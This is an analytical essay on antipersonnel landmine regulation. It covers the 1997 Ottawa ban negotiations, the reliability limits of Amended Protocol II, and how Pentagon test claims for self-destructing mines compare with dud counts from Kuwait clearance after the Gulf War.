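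Even a mine with a perfect timer can be set off by a child as well as by a soldier while it is live, and Human Rights Watch noted that civilians often return within the 120 days that the protocol allows for self-deactivation. They also don't know when a mine will destroy itself, so they may be nearby when it does. This objection is much weaker for a mine that lasts four hours than for one that lasts thirty days, so negotiators could have partly answered it by demanding shorter timers.

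Some governments also had a political objection to self-destructing mines, which shorter timers would not have answered. In late 1994 the United States and Britain tried to persuade other countries to replace long-lived mines with self-destructing ones, but the initiative collapsed within months. Some governments told Human Rights Watch that they did not want to make the world safe for American mines. In February 1997 the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament reported that some developing countries called landmines "the poor man's weapons", according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. A simple mine cost about $3, and armies had an estimated 100 million long-lived mines in stock. A poor country would have had to destroy its cheap mines while richer countries kept their expensive ones.

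Human Rights Watch concluded that there would have been no treaty if self-destructing mines had been allowed. It had campaigned for the ban, so it was not neutral, but the failure in 1994 supports its view. It also warned that one exception would lead to others. If the United States claimed that it needed self-destructing mines for mobile warfare, a country with a long hostile border could claim with equal justification that it needed permanent mines behind a fence.

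An exemption would also have weakened enforcement. Antipersonnel mines found in a warehouse would not by themselves have proved a violation, because an inspector would also have had to check whether each type had a working timer and battery, and how often they failed. A government whose mines were still live after six months could have said that they fell within the permitted failure rate. A ban helps less with mines already in the ground, because a government can always claim that a mine is older than the treaty or that rebels laid it.

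Blagden's study also cast doubt on whether armies needed antipersonnel mines. It examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines played a major role in determining the outcome. Many useful weapons would fail that test, and the ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the study. The finding is compatible with the American claim that mines would save soldiers' lives in particular battles, but it makes it harder to argue that a country would lose a war without them.

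### What the United States asked for at Oslo

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, the United States announced that it would join the negotiations. It wanted to keep using antipersonnel mines in Korea and to preserve several anti-tank systems that contained them. It also sought a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked.

The American request for an exception in Korea relied more on fencing mines off than on fitting them with timers. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Bill Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans, 27 miles from Seoul. In his view, the mines there did not endanger civilians because they lay in marked areas along a border zone with no villages. When other delegations refused a permanent exception, the Americans asked for a nine-year delay instead. An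 official told The Independent that the earlier treaty on conventional weapons had given states the same period.

The dispute over anti-tank systems was more technical. American aircraft could drop Gator containers, each holding 72 anti-tank and 22 antipersonnel mines. The antipersonnel mines were there to stop soldiers from walking in and removing the anti-tank mines. Many other armies protected their anti-tank mines by attaching anti-handling devices to them, which the draft treaty allowed. The Americans proposed extending the definition of these devices to include those placed "near" the mine. This would have let them keep three of their systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

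Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems and banned American ones. Both designs do serve the same military purpose, but a device attached to an anti-tank mine mainly threatens someone who interferes with that mine, while small mines scattered around it threaten anyone who walks past. Delegates also asked what distance counted as "near". One of them told Velin that calling the small mines anti-handling devices was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". In its own fact sheet, the White House called them anti-handling devices when explaining their purpose and "APL", for antipersonnel landmines, when reporting how well they had done in tests.

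Venezuela also asked for an exception that would let it use mines when its security was seriously threatened. Australia proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants, which would have put a very strict performance standard inside the ban. The conference rejected Australia's proposal, partly because delegates did not believe that anyone had such a mine or was developing one. The treaty would therefore ban even a mine that could reliably recognise a soldier.

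African countries did the most to defeat the American proposals for exceptions. They made up about a third of the full participants, and some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, had very many mines in the ground. If they voted together, no exception was likely to get a two-thirds majority. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American requests, but many delegates saw little to gain from a weaker treaty. They expected China and Russia to stay out whatever its terms, so the United States might have been the only major producer it attracted.

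On 16 September the American delegation asked for 24 hours to find support. The next day its leader, Eric Newsom, announced that the effort had failed, and the Oslo conference approved the draft (RFE/RL 1997). Clinton declined to sign and ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to self-destructing antipersonnel mines by 2003 and to the mines in Korea by 2006.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth state ratified it (Maslen 2007, *A Guide to Mine Action and Explosive Remnants of War*). It forbids its parties to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They also may not develop or make such mines, obtain or store them, pass them on to others, or help anyone else do any of these things. Austria's first draft justified the ban on the grounds that the mines were excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Austria removed this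 justification after some governments objected that it implied they had broken the law in the past.

The deadlines became longer during the negotiations, as Maslen and Herby describe, and withdrawal became slower.

| | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Final treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible extra year | Four years |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible extra two | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten years |
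| Withdrawing | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with no effect during an armed conflict |

A party that needs more time for clearance must explain why, and the other parties decide by majority vote whether to grant it. Until the party has finished, it must mark, monitor and fence the mined land to at least the standard in the 1996 CCW protocol. Britain, with the Falkland Islands in mind, wanted an exception for land of little economic value but did not get it.

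Parties to the ban treaty must report to the UN within 180 days of joining and every year after that, though diplomats expected many governments to miss these deadlines. The reports must list each party's stocks by type and quantity, mined areas, mines destroyed, and the technical characteristics of the mines it owns. The CCW protocol, by contrast, lets governments choose which subjects to report on.

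The rules on inspection were a compromise between Germany, which wanted verification like that in arms control treaties, and Mexico, which initially opposed any verification. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the party can take the matter to a meeting of the parties, where a majority of those voting can send up to nine experts. Under the treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, the experts can stay in the country for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. They must give at least 72 hours' notice, and the host may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment. If they find a violation, the parties can ask the government to correct it, but the treaty sets no penalty.

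A ban makes violations easier to recognise, but someone still has to find them. A senior diplomat who did not attend the Oslo conference told Velin that mines are easy to hide and smuggle, and can be made without a large factory. The ICRC had advised governments not to let this hold up the treaty, because states had largely obeyed earlier weapons bans that had no verification. A short treaty also has less room for verification rules. In 1997 the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* estimated that the draft would fit on fewer than ten pages, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is also a ban, took 172. Much of that length sets out how inspectors check factories and stocks.

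The treaty allows no reservations, so parties cannot opt out of individual articles, but they can declare how they interpret them. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that merely taking part in a UN operation with an ally that uses mines would not count as helping that ally to use them.

Withdrawal was harder to settle. Some governments wanted no right to leave, because a state would be most likely to leave during a war, when the ban mattered most. The final text requires a withdrawing party to explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and the party remains bound for another six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that expects a war can still withdraw early enough to avoid this, as several European governments later did.

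### Does a ban need measurement?

Applying the ban to most antipersonnel mines requires no measurement. Anybody with a reference book can recognise the common types, and their failure rates are irrelevant. Measurement becomes necessary in borderline cases, because the definition depends on how a mine goes off.

The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure, kill or incapacitate somebody. The drafters left out the word "primarily", which critics had called a loophole in the CCW protocol. A mine that a soldier watches and fires by remote control falls outside the definition because the soldier sets it off rather than the victim. The Soviet MON-50, which throws fragments in one direction, is legal with a hand-operated firing device and illegal with a tripwire, so an inspector who finds one in a depot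 also needs to know which fuzes the army keeps for it.

Anti-vehicle mines are harder to classify. An anti-handling device does not by itself make one an antipersonnel mine. The treaty defines such a device as one that reacts when somebody tampers with the mine or tries to "otherwise intentionally disturb" it, a phrase that Britain proposed. Several delegations at Oslo understood this definition to exclude a device so sensitive that an innocent touch would set it off, and held that a mine with such a device was an antipersonnel mine. But the text does not specify the force or angle at which a touch stops being innocent, though engineers can measure both. The ICRC study mentions a Chinese mine, the T72B, that explodes when tilted by 15 degrees.

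Pressure fuzes raise the same difficulty. According to the ICRC study, anti-tank mines typically need a load of about 100 to 300 kilograms to detonate, and antipersonnel mines about 5 to 50. Most mines are easy to classify, but a heavy man with a pack can weigh more than 100 kilograms, and a running person presses harder on the ground than one standing still. The treaty sets no minimum load for an anti-vehicle mine.

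Fuzes of the same type also vary in the load that sets them off. Suppose that the firing loads of a factory's fuzes follow a bell curve with an average of 150 kilograms and a standard deviation of 20 kilograms. About six fuzes in a thousand would fire under a load of 100 kilograms, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the average. Inspectors would need to test about 480 fuzes at that load to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that fired. They could test fewer if they measured each fuze's exact firing load and assumed that the loads followed a bell curve. Either way, somebody would have to set a performance standard by deciding whether six in a thousand is enough to make the mine illegal.

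Governments can avoid this calculation by considering only what the designer intended. Campaigners argue that any mine a person can set off by accident is illegal, and governments that disagree can point to the word "designed". The campaigners can reply that the Oslo delegates looked at effects when they dealt with improvised devices, and agreed that anything that functions as an antipersonnel mine counts as one. The delegates did not say whether to judge a factory-made anti-vehicle mine by its design or its effects. Canada's statute, published by Justice Canada, covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode because of a person. This would include an anti-tank mine that a soldier has fitted with a weaker shear wire, but it is unclear whether it includes an unaltered mine with a sensitive fuze.

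The treaty also requires some counting, because a party may keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" of mines for training deminers. The treaty gives no figure. Several delegations said that the phrase meant one or two thousand, but an observer at Oslo recalled that Italy had once taken it to mean 200,000.

Clearance depends on measurement most of all. A party must destroy "all" antipersonnel mines in its mined areas, but clearance teams cannot prove that a field is empty. The ICRC study put their success rate at 99.6 per cent, which would leave about four mines behind in a field of 1,000.

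## What tests promised and what clearance teams found, 1991–2020

American officials lost the argument over self-destructing mines in 1997, but the United States kept millions of these mines and continued to defend their reliability. Their largest test in combat was the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft and artillery scattered about 118,000 of them over Iraq and Kuwait. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Military Operations* (2002) that a clearance company in Kuwait had reported more than a hundred times as many unexploded mines as the Pentagon's claimed failure rate predicted.

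### From launch to dead battery

Nearly all the mines came from Gator bombs. The rest came from two kinds of artillery shell: ADAM, which holds 36 antipersonnel mines, and RAAM, which holds nine antitank mines. All of them go through much the same stages.

A scatterable mine needs two signals at launch before it will arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of a shell, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer. A countdown then gives the mine time to come to rest and any aircraft that dropped it time to get away. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails and blows itself up at once. The others stay active until something triggers them or the self-destruct timer runs out. An ADAM mine throws out triplines, and *MIL-P-48189D(AR)*, the military specification for the shell, requires the mine to explode when somebody pulls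 one with a force of 140 grams.

The mines self-destruct after 80 to 100 per cent of the time set on the timer, so a field of four-hour mines starts to destroy itself after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should run out within 90 to 120 days. To allow for slow timers, disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching unexploded Gators, about 50 per cent longer than the maximum setting of 15 days.

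### What 67,000 tests can show

By 2002 the Pentagon had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing antitank and antipersonnel mines at a proving ground over 14 years. Its mine program office told GAO that no live mines remained after the tests. The office put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent and of the battery back-up at more than 99.999 per cent.

The State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions on the New United States Landmine Policy* (2004) went further and reported "no failures of the self-destruct system" in over 67,000 tests. This claim is stronger because a mine can miss its self-destruct time but no longer be live when the test ends. It is hard to reconcile with the White House's 1997 statement that one antipersonnel mine in 32,000 had exploded an hour late, unless the later total excluded that test or the State Department did not count lateness as a failure.

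Suppose all 67,000 mines did work. By the formula used earlier for the 1996 limits, a perfect run of that length rules out a true failure rate above about 45 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. That supports the figure of 99.99 per cent, which allows 100 failures in a million, and would have done so even if two mines had failed. The 1996 protocol's limit of one mine in a thousand still active is about 22 times higher than 45 in a million, so American mines met the standard easily if the proving ground resembled a battlefield.

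The figure for the battery has much weaker support. It would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to show directly that fewer than 10 batteries in a million outlast their limit. A mine that blows itself up on time also doesn't show how its battery would have behaved later. Engineers could have tested batteries separately or disabled some of the timers, but the Pentagon cited the same 67,000 tests for both reliability rates.

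In 2020 the Trump administration allowed commanders to plan for the use of antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, which announced the change, put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at "6 in 1 million". Showing this by testing whole mines would take about 500,000 trials without a failure, more than seven times the number of tests the Pentagon had reported.

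The Pentagon may instead have multiplied separate failure rates for the timer and the battery. But the 2002 rates would give one live mine in a billion, so the 2020 figure of six in a million must have come from other numbers or another method. If one timer in 10,000 fails, the 2020 figure would mean that the battery also failed in 6 per cent of the mines whose timers had failed. The figure may be right, but the 67,000 tests do not establish it.

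The record from Kuwait was still relevant to the antipersonnel mines that the army owned in 2020. Newer technology could in principle explain the improvement, and Jim Garamone of the Pentagon's news service described the mines as a significant departure from those used in the Gulf War. However, the Pentagon had told GAO that all American mines since 1970 had used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. The United States last produced antipersonnel mines in 1997, according to *United States*, a country profile by Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign against mines.

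### One sector in Kuwait

American forces reported using 117,634 mines in the war, of which 116,770 were Gators. Aircraft dropped the Gators to keep Iraqi forces off the Al Jaber airbase in Kuwait, to hamper Scud missile launchers, and to protect the flanks of American units. The Marines also fired 12 ADAM and 48 RAAM shells to defend a position north of the airbase. At the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, all these mines should have left about 12 duds.

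After the war Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres that included Al Jaber. CMS employed more than 500 people there, about 150 of them retired American military bomb disposal experts. In 1993 it reported to the US Army that it had found 1,977 dud American mines, more than the roughly 1,700 that the ICRC's study later mentioned.

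| Type of mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector | Duds as a share of mines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| RAAM, antitank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

In September 2002 Marshall Billingslea, a senior official, replied to a draft of GAO's report on behalf of the Department of Defense. He called the data from the company CMS "questionable" and said that CMS had misidentified some ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. His main example was the count of 746 RAAM duds. American forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines, so the count implied an impossible failure rate of 173 per cent. He also accused GAO of confusing mines with unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions, which he said made the mines look less reliable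 than they were.

Either the count of RAAM mines or the record of how many the Marines fired must be wrong. CMS listed these duds as M75s, the official name of a different antitank mine. American forces had 43,900 M75s in the region but reported laying none. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy.

The dud rate of the antipersonnel Gators is also suspicious. They left duds about 13 times as often as the antitank Gators from the same bombs, and nothing in the Pentagon's trials suggested such a large difference.

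Even so, identification errors would have to be enormous for the claimed failure rate to be correct. Excluding the RAAM mines, CMS still reported 1,231 duds from 117,202 mines, or slightly more than 1 per cent. If nine out of ten of these were something else, the remaining 123 would still be about ten times the number expected from the entire war at the claimed rate. Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. But those forces had taken only about two million self-destructing mines to the region, and even if they had used every one, the claimed rate would have produced about 200 duds.

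GAO defended the company's data on several grounds. The Pentagon supplied no alternative figures, and a 1996 army study had relied on the company's data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield. The Pentagon's program manager for mines, who visited the operation while it was under way, wrote that the company's methods and records seemed thorough and accurate, and that he had seen unexploded American ordnance himself. Kuwait also paid CMS by the area cleared, not by the item found, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate its count. However, GAO relied on interviews with seven former employees, who stood by the figures, and did not examine the evidence behind the company's report.

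Mines that never armed could explain much of the gap between 12 and 1,977. In Gator trials, 99 per cent of the mines survived hitting the ground, and 97 per cent of the surviving antitank mines and 95 per cent of the surviving antipersonnel mines armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators used in the Gulf would have landed intact without arming, and presumably stayed where they fell. CMS found 1,046 Gators. In theory, all of these could have been unarmed, and the timers in the armed mines could have worked as well as the Pentagon said. GAO's comparison equates the rate at which timers fail with the rate at which mines remain on the ground, which is bound to be higher.

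This explanation supports the Pentagon's figure for the timers but does not show that the duds were harmless. The CMS employees said the mines had failed to self-destruct and might have exploded if disturbed. Some also thought they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. By then the batteries should have been dead for many months.

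### Checking the count against the 10 per cent limit

The count from Kuwait is a rare chance to see how one would apply the 1996 protocol's limits to mines used in combat. The Gulf War came before the protocol, so nobody could have violated those limits there.

American forces used 27,967 antipersonnel mines, the only kind that the limits cover, and CMS reported 1,026 duds. That is a rate of 3.7 per cent, well below the 10 per cent allowed for failures to self-destruct. The ADAM mines alone far exceeded that limit, with 185 duds out of 432, or 43 per cent. A government and its critics could therefore reach opposite conclusions about compliance by quoting different figures.

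The lower figure is unreliable because it compares duds from one sector with mines used across the whole war. Some of the mines fell in Iraq or in other parts of Kuwait, where any duds are missing from the company's count. If fewer than about 10,300 antipersonnel mines, or 37 per cent of the total, landed in the CMS sector, more than 10 per cent of them were duds. The records needed to settle this are poor. In a report written after the war, the army complained that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions "without reporting or recording" them. Ground troops later moved through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about.

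The location is less of a problem for the ADAM mines. The Marines fired them north of Al Jaber, so most of them probably landed in the sector that CMS cleared. But the 432 mines came from only 12 shells, and mines from the same shell share its speed, its landing area and any manufacturing defect, so they provide much less information than 432 independent trials. The impossible RAAM count also casts doubt on the ADAM count. If the artillery fired more RAAM shells than it recorded, it may have fired more ADAM shells as well, and the true failure rate would then be lower than 43 per cent.

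Under the protocol, a dud counts as a failure only if it had armed, and nobody knows how many of these had. At the arming rate in the Gator trials, roughly 1,400 antipersonnel mines would have landed intact without arming, more than the 1,026 CMS found. Even the full count is therefore compatible with a failure rate close to zero under the protocol's definition.

The protocol also limits how many mines may still work after 120 days, and 28 working mines out of 27,967 would have exceeded that limit. CMS treated all the duds as hazardous as a safety precaution, which does not show how many still worked. Clearance teams normally blow up a dud Gator where it lies, from a distance, which destroys the evidence of whether it still worked.

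These figures also come mostly from a type of mine that the United States had rarely used in combat. In 2002 more than 8 million of its roughly 8.8 million self-destructing antipersonnel mines were ADAM mines, but nearly all the mines it had used in combat were Gators.

### One test, three failure rates

Range test results can be just as ambiguous. In one test of Volcano, another American system for scattering mines, 66 of 564 mines failed, or 11.7 per cent, an apparent breach of the 10 per cent limit. GAO lists only one of these as a hazardous dud, meaning a mine that could still explode. Another 24 had not armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. GAO does not classify the other 34.

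| What counts as a failure | Mines | Share of the 564 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the testers recorded as a failure | 66 | 11.7% |
| A listed dud, hazardous or not | 25 | 4.4% |
| A hazardous dud | 1 | 0.2% |

Each of these definitions suits different people. A commander who needs an obstacle for 48 hours loses part of it when a mine explodes early or fails to arm. His own troops worry more about a mine that explodes late, because they may already be crossing the field. A deminer has to deal with every dud. By the protocol's measure, the failure rate in the Volcano test was far below 10 per cent.

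It is less clear whether these mines would have met the limit of one in a thousand. One hazardous dud in 564 is nearly twice that rate, but the sample is too small to prove a violation, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.01 per cent to almost 1 per cent. The dud might also have gone dead before the 120 days were up. In any case, the limits do not cover antitank mines, and the standard mixed Volcano canister holds five of them for each antipersonnel mine.

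*MIL-P-48189D(AR)* sets out a procedure for deciding whether an ADAM mine that failed to fire in a test is a hazardous dud. The testers first wait until the maximum self-destruct time has passed. They then pull a tripline on each of the mine's tripline circuits, and if nothing happens, they move the mine twice to set off its anti-disturbance switch. If it still doesn't explode, they leave it for another full self-destruct period. A mine that fires at any of these steps is a hazardous dud.

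This procedure is stricter than the protocol in one respect, because testers can begin within days, while the battery should still have some charge. But it is suitable only for a test range, since clearance teams in Kuwait could not tug on a tripline to find out whether a mine was safe.

The Pentagon gave GAO records of reliability problems in eight of its self-destructing systems, and these records do not fit well with the State Department's claim of no failures in 67,000 tests. An army study in July 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. The army suspended one lot of ADAM mines after it failed a stockpile test. In a Gator trial, an antitank mine did not explode when the testers triggered it, but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. The Pentagon may have kept these tests separate from the 67,000, or excluded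 mines that failed for reasons unrelated to the timer. Outsiders cannot tell which without the definitions and raw results.

### Sand, snow and slope

The army's 1998 field manual on mine warfare, which GAO quotes, warned soldiers that two to five per cent of American scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended". That is 200 to 500 times the failure rate the program office gave GAO. The manual's figure may also cover mines that explode early, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

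At the manual's rate, the mines used in the Gulf War would have produced about 2,400 to 5,900 failures. The company's count from one sector is at least of that order of magnitude, whereas the claimed rate of one in 10,000 would have produced far fewer failures. If the manual was right, the army should have expected much of what CMS found.

American antipersonnel mines would still easily meet the 10 per cent limit at this rate, but the battery would matter much more. If 5 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, the battery can fail in at most one in 50 of those to meet the protocol's limit of one in a thousand. To reach six in a million, it can fail in only about one in 8,300. That is demanding for a battery that has been through the same landing as the failed timer.

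The manuals also warned that self-destruction becomes less reliable when mines land on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow or hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. Mines from artillery shells have to settle within 30 seconds of impact or they will not arm. Rocks and plants can stop the triplines from spreading out. In snow, a mine may sink at an angle that sets off its anti-handling device too early, and some mines break apart on concrete.

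Most of these problems make a mine less useful to the army but no more dangerous to civilians, since a mine that explodes early or never arms will not kill a farmer later. Sand can make a mine both less useful and more dangerous. Marines in the Gulf found that wind buried some surface mines and uncovered others. A clearance team can easily overlook a buried dud, which then stays in the ground uncounted.

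Testers tried to reproduce some difficult conditions. The ADAM specification requires them to keep the shells for at least 24 hours at about −32 to −21 °C, 21 °C or 63 °C before firing. The State Department said that the 67,000 tests had covered a wide range of conditions. But *TM 9-1345-203-12*, an army technical manual, tells soldiers not to use the M86, a hand-placed antipersonnel mine, below about −32 °C, because it may self-destruct within five minutes or later than its timer setting. An army can avoid the problem by following this instruction, but the protocol's limits contain no exception for cold weather.

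Pentagon experts told GAO that incorrect use of the mines might also explain some of the duds in Kuwait. Cluster bomblets, which had no timers, also failed more often in the Gulf than the Pentagon expected. This suggests that the ground and the way the weapons were delivered caused some of the failures.

### Russian mines without a denominator

Comparable figures for Russian self-destructing mines are hard to find. The main types are the PFM-1S, a small blast mine, and the POM-2 and POM-3, which throw metal fragments. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* lists all three among the mines used in Ukraine since February 2022, with their origin and how they explode, but gives no failure rates.

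The POM-3 is the most sophisticated. Armament Research Services' *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* (2022) explains that the mine's sensor recognises footsteps by comparing ground vibrations with a stored catalogue. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2022) says that the mine reportedly has a self-destruct device, but that little information about it is public.

Some POM-3s have malfunctioned. Human Rights Watch (2022) published a photograph of several that had failed to deploy, which deminers found beside the remains of their delivery canister in the Kharkiv region in March 2022. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these few duds without knowing how many mines Russian forces fired, and only the Russian army is likely to have that number. The duds also don't show whether their timers would have worked, because they never deployed properly.

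Counting the duds is dangerous because a deminer who approaches a POM-3 to check whether it is dead may set it off. In *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine*, James Cowan, head of the mine clearance charity HALO Trust, says his organisation has no response to such mines and needs money for robots that can deal with them from a distance.

Even if Russia published the manufacturer's test results for the POM-3, they would not show how all of these mines perform in the field, because some have been modified. The POM-3 normally falls from a rocket by parachute and sticks into the ground. Fenix Insight's *POM-3 modified for dropping by UAV* (2025) describes mines adapted for release from small drones, with a piece of heated plastic pipe moulded over the cap. It was unclear whether they still had their parachutes.

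## How the standard and the ban were kept, 1999–2021

Russia's silence about its mines was normal among the parties to the 1996 protocol. Its older mines came under the protocol's reliability limits on 3 December 2007, when a nine-year deferral ended. Eleven months later, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties* (2008) that the date had passed with little information about who had complied, and that no other party had asked about it.

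Amended Protocol II has fewer recorded breaches than the Mine Ban Treaty. The final documents of the protocol's 2007 and 2011 conferences list no violators, whereas Greece, Ukraine and Eritrea were openly in breach of the ban in 2021. But the ban required far more of its parties, and outsiders could tell much more easily when one broke it.

| | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
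| Parties | 88 in 2007, 106 in 2021 | 155 in 2007, 164 in 2021 |
| Share of parties filing an annual report | 52% in 2007, 55% in 2011 | 45% for 2020 |
| Stocks | No duty to destroy them | Over 55 million mines destroyed, 3.6 million overdue |
| Production by parties | Probably active in India, Pakistan and Russia | None known in 2020–21 |
| New use by a party's own forces | Russia in 2006–07, not necessarily unlawful | Yemen in 2011 |
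| Recorded breaches | None in the 2007 and 2011 documents | Stocks in Greece and Ukraine, clearance in Eritrea, use in Yemen |

Most members of the protocol had also accepted the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference* (2007) counted only ten that had not, and called the protocol "largely irrelevant". Finland and Sri Lanka later joined the ban, while Georgia and Lebanon joined only the protocol, so the number was again ten in 2021. Those ten included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Landmine Monitor (2021) estimated that these five together held about 45 million antipersonnel mines, and that all the countries outside the ban held fewer than 50 million. The protocol therefore covered most of the world's remaining mines, and would have mattered a great deal if its limits were being met.

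### The deadline of 2007

Five countries had postponed reliability limits. Two of them, Belarus and Ukraine, had also joined the ban and had to destroy their antipersonnel mines anyway, so the deadline mattered mainly for China, Pakistan and Russia. A year before the deadline, several delegations asked for details of the steps taken to meet it, and Human Rights Watch (2006) regretted that China and Pakistan gave none.

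The parties met again in Geneva on 6 November 2007, four weeks before the deadline. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010), China's ambassador, Cheng Jingye, said that the army had destroyed more than 50 tons of obsolete antipersonnel mines and had begun to modify others. He did not say how many mines this was. Later that morning a colleague assured the meeting that China's mines would meet the requirements by the deadline. But a year later, in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Cheng Jingye*, Cheng (2008) reported that the army was still destroying mines that did not meet the requirements.

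This was not necessarily a breach, because the protocol restricts the use and transfer of substandard mines but lets armies keep them. An inspector could not have proved a breach just by finding a stockpile.

Russia's delegate said that his country had stopped making blast mines more than ten years earlier and had recently destroyed about 9 million antipersonnel mines. He also mentioned a national system of technical requirements for mines, but did not say whether the millions that remained could meet the limits. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2007) of the conference restated that the deferral period would expire on 3 December 2007. Because Russia took part in the conference, it could not easily argue that its nine years ran from 2005, when it joined the protocol.

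Pakistan was the only country that clearly claimed to have made all the technical changes, and Human Rights Watch noted that this claim was a single sentence.

Neither India nor the United States had postponed compliance. India's delegate said that it had produced no undetectable mines since the start of 1997, and that its army had laid its mines inside fenced and marked areas during defensive operations and removed them afterwards. If his account was accurate, India was relying on the exemption for guarded fields, so the performance standard hardly affected it. The United States said that its own policy was stricter than the protocol because it also ruled out long-lived antivehicle mines.

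None of these statements included a failure rate, a sample size or a test report. Peter Herby of the ICRC asked the conference to say in its report if it could not establish how far the countries had got, and to make the question a priority in future. In its final document, the conference instead welcomed declarations by Belarus, China and Latvia that their deferrals had ended. (Latvia had postponed only the rule on detectability.) It also asked every country that had used the option to explain what it had done and to withdraw its declaration formally, which required only a letter. The entry for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* in the Dutch government's treaty database still lists the deferrals of Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine and shows no withdrawals. It does not list Latvia's. An outdated declaration doesn't prove that a country's mines are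 substandard.

### Reports that nobody had to check

The annual conference had an agenda item for questions arising from the national reports. At the morning session in November 2007, the president used it to announce that 46 of the 88 parties had filed a report. He then asked whether the United Nations should stop issuing the reports on paper. Five delegations spoke in favour and the conference agreed, but nobody asked about the content of any report.

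The reports consist of seven forms, A to G. Form C covers technical requirements and is where test results would most naturally go, but a government can fill it in by describing "steps taken". If nothing has changed since the previous year, it can send a summary sheet instead. India did this for most of its forms in 2011, according to the synopsis in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2011). China's report for that year arrived more than seven months late, two days before the conference.

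In 2008 the parties set up a group of experts that met every year before the conference. The group met for two days in April 2010, and UN Geneva (2010) describes a strong wish among the parties to continue its work on improvised explosive devices. In 2011 the conference told the group to study what governments were reporting, with a focus on Form B. That form covers mine clearance, so it cannot show whether new mines meet the limits.

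The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* contains more than a thousand reports that governments submitted between 2006 and early 2025, including 17 from China and two from Bangladesh. Low reporting was still a concern in November 2025, when the United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025) listed reports from 66 of 107 parties, with none from Pakistan.

The standard probably influenced what some manufacturers made. By 2008 the South Korean company Hanwha had reportedly been producing a self-destructing mine, the KM-74, for two years. Pakistan was reportedly making its first remotely delivered antipersonnel mines, designed to self-destruct and self-deactivate, and India was reportedly making a detectable version of the M14, a small plastic mine. Human Rights Watch asked all three for details.

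In its 2007 statement, Human Rights Watch had objected that countries were using the protocol to justify production that most of the world had renounced. The objection is fair if these armies would otherwise have bought no mines. But all three countries had refused to join the ban, so their armies would probably have bought old designs, and the new ones were an improvement on those. The size of the improvement depends on failure rates that none of the three published.

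### What the ban's members destroyed, and what they kept

The ban's results are much easier to count than the standard's. By October 2021, 94 parties had declared that they had destroyed all their stocks, and another 67 that they never had any. Only Greece and Ukraine were known to have mines left to destroy, and the small island state of Tuvalu had never filed its first report.

Greece should have finished destroying its mines in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010. Greece still had 343,413 mines and destroyed none in 2020. Ukraine had about 3.3 million and destroyed 456 that year. At that rate, it would need more than 7,000 years to finish. Ukraine's defence ministry, a NATO agency and a chemical plant had an agreement to destroy the country's PFM mines, but it was terminated in 2020 and they were looking for a new one.

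The two governments disclosed the breaches themselves by reporting these numbers. The other parties responded mildly. The president of the parties' annual meeting passed on Ukraine's assurance that it was doing its best, and by 2021 the parties had never sent any of the expert missions that the treaty allows.

Yemen's breach was more serious. In 2013 its government admitted that troops had laid antipersonnel mines near the capital in 2011, although Yemen had declared its stock destroyed in 2002. A declaration under the ban can therefore be as unreliable as one under the protocol. Under the ban, however, the presence of the mines was enough to contradict Yemen's declaration, whatever their failure rate.

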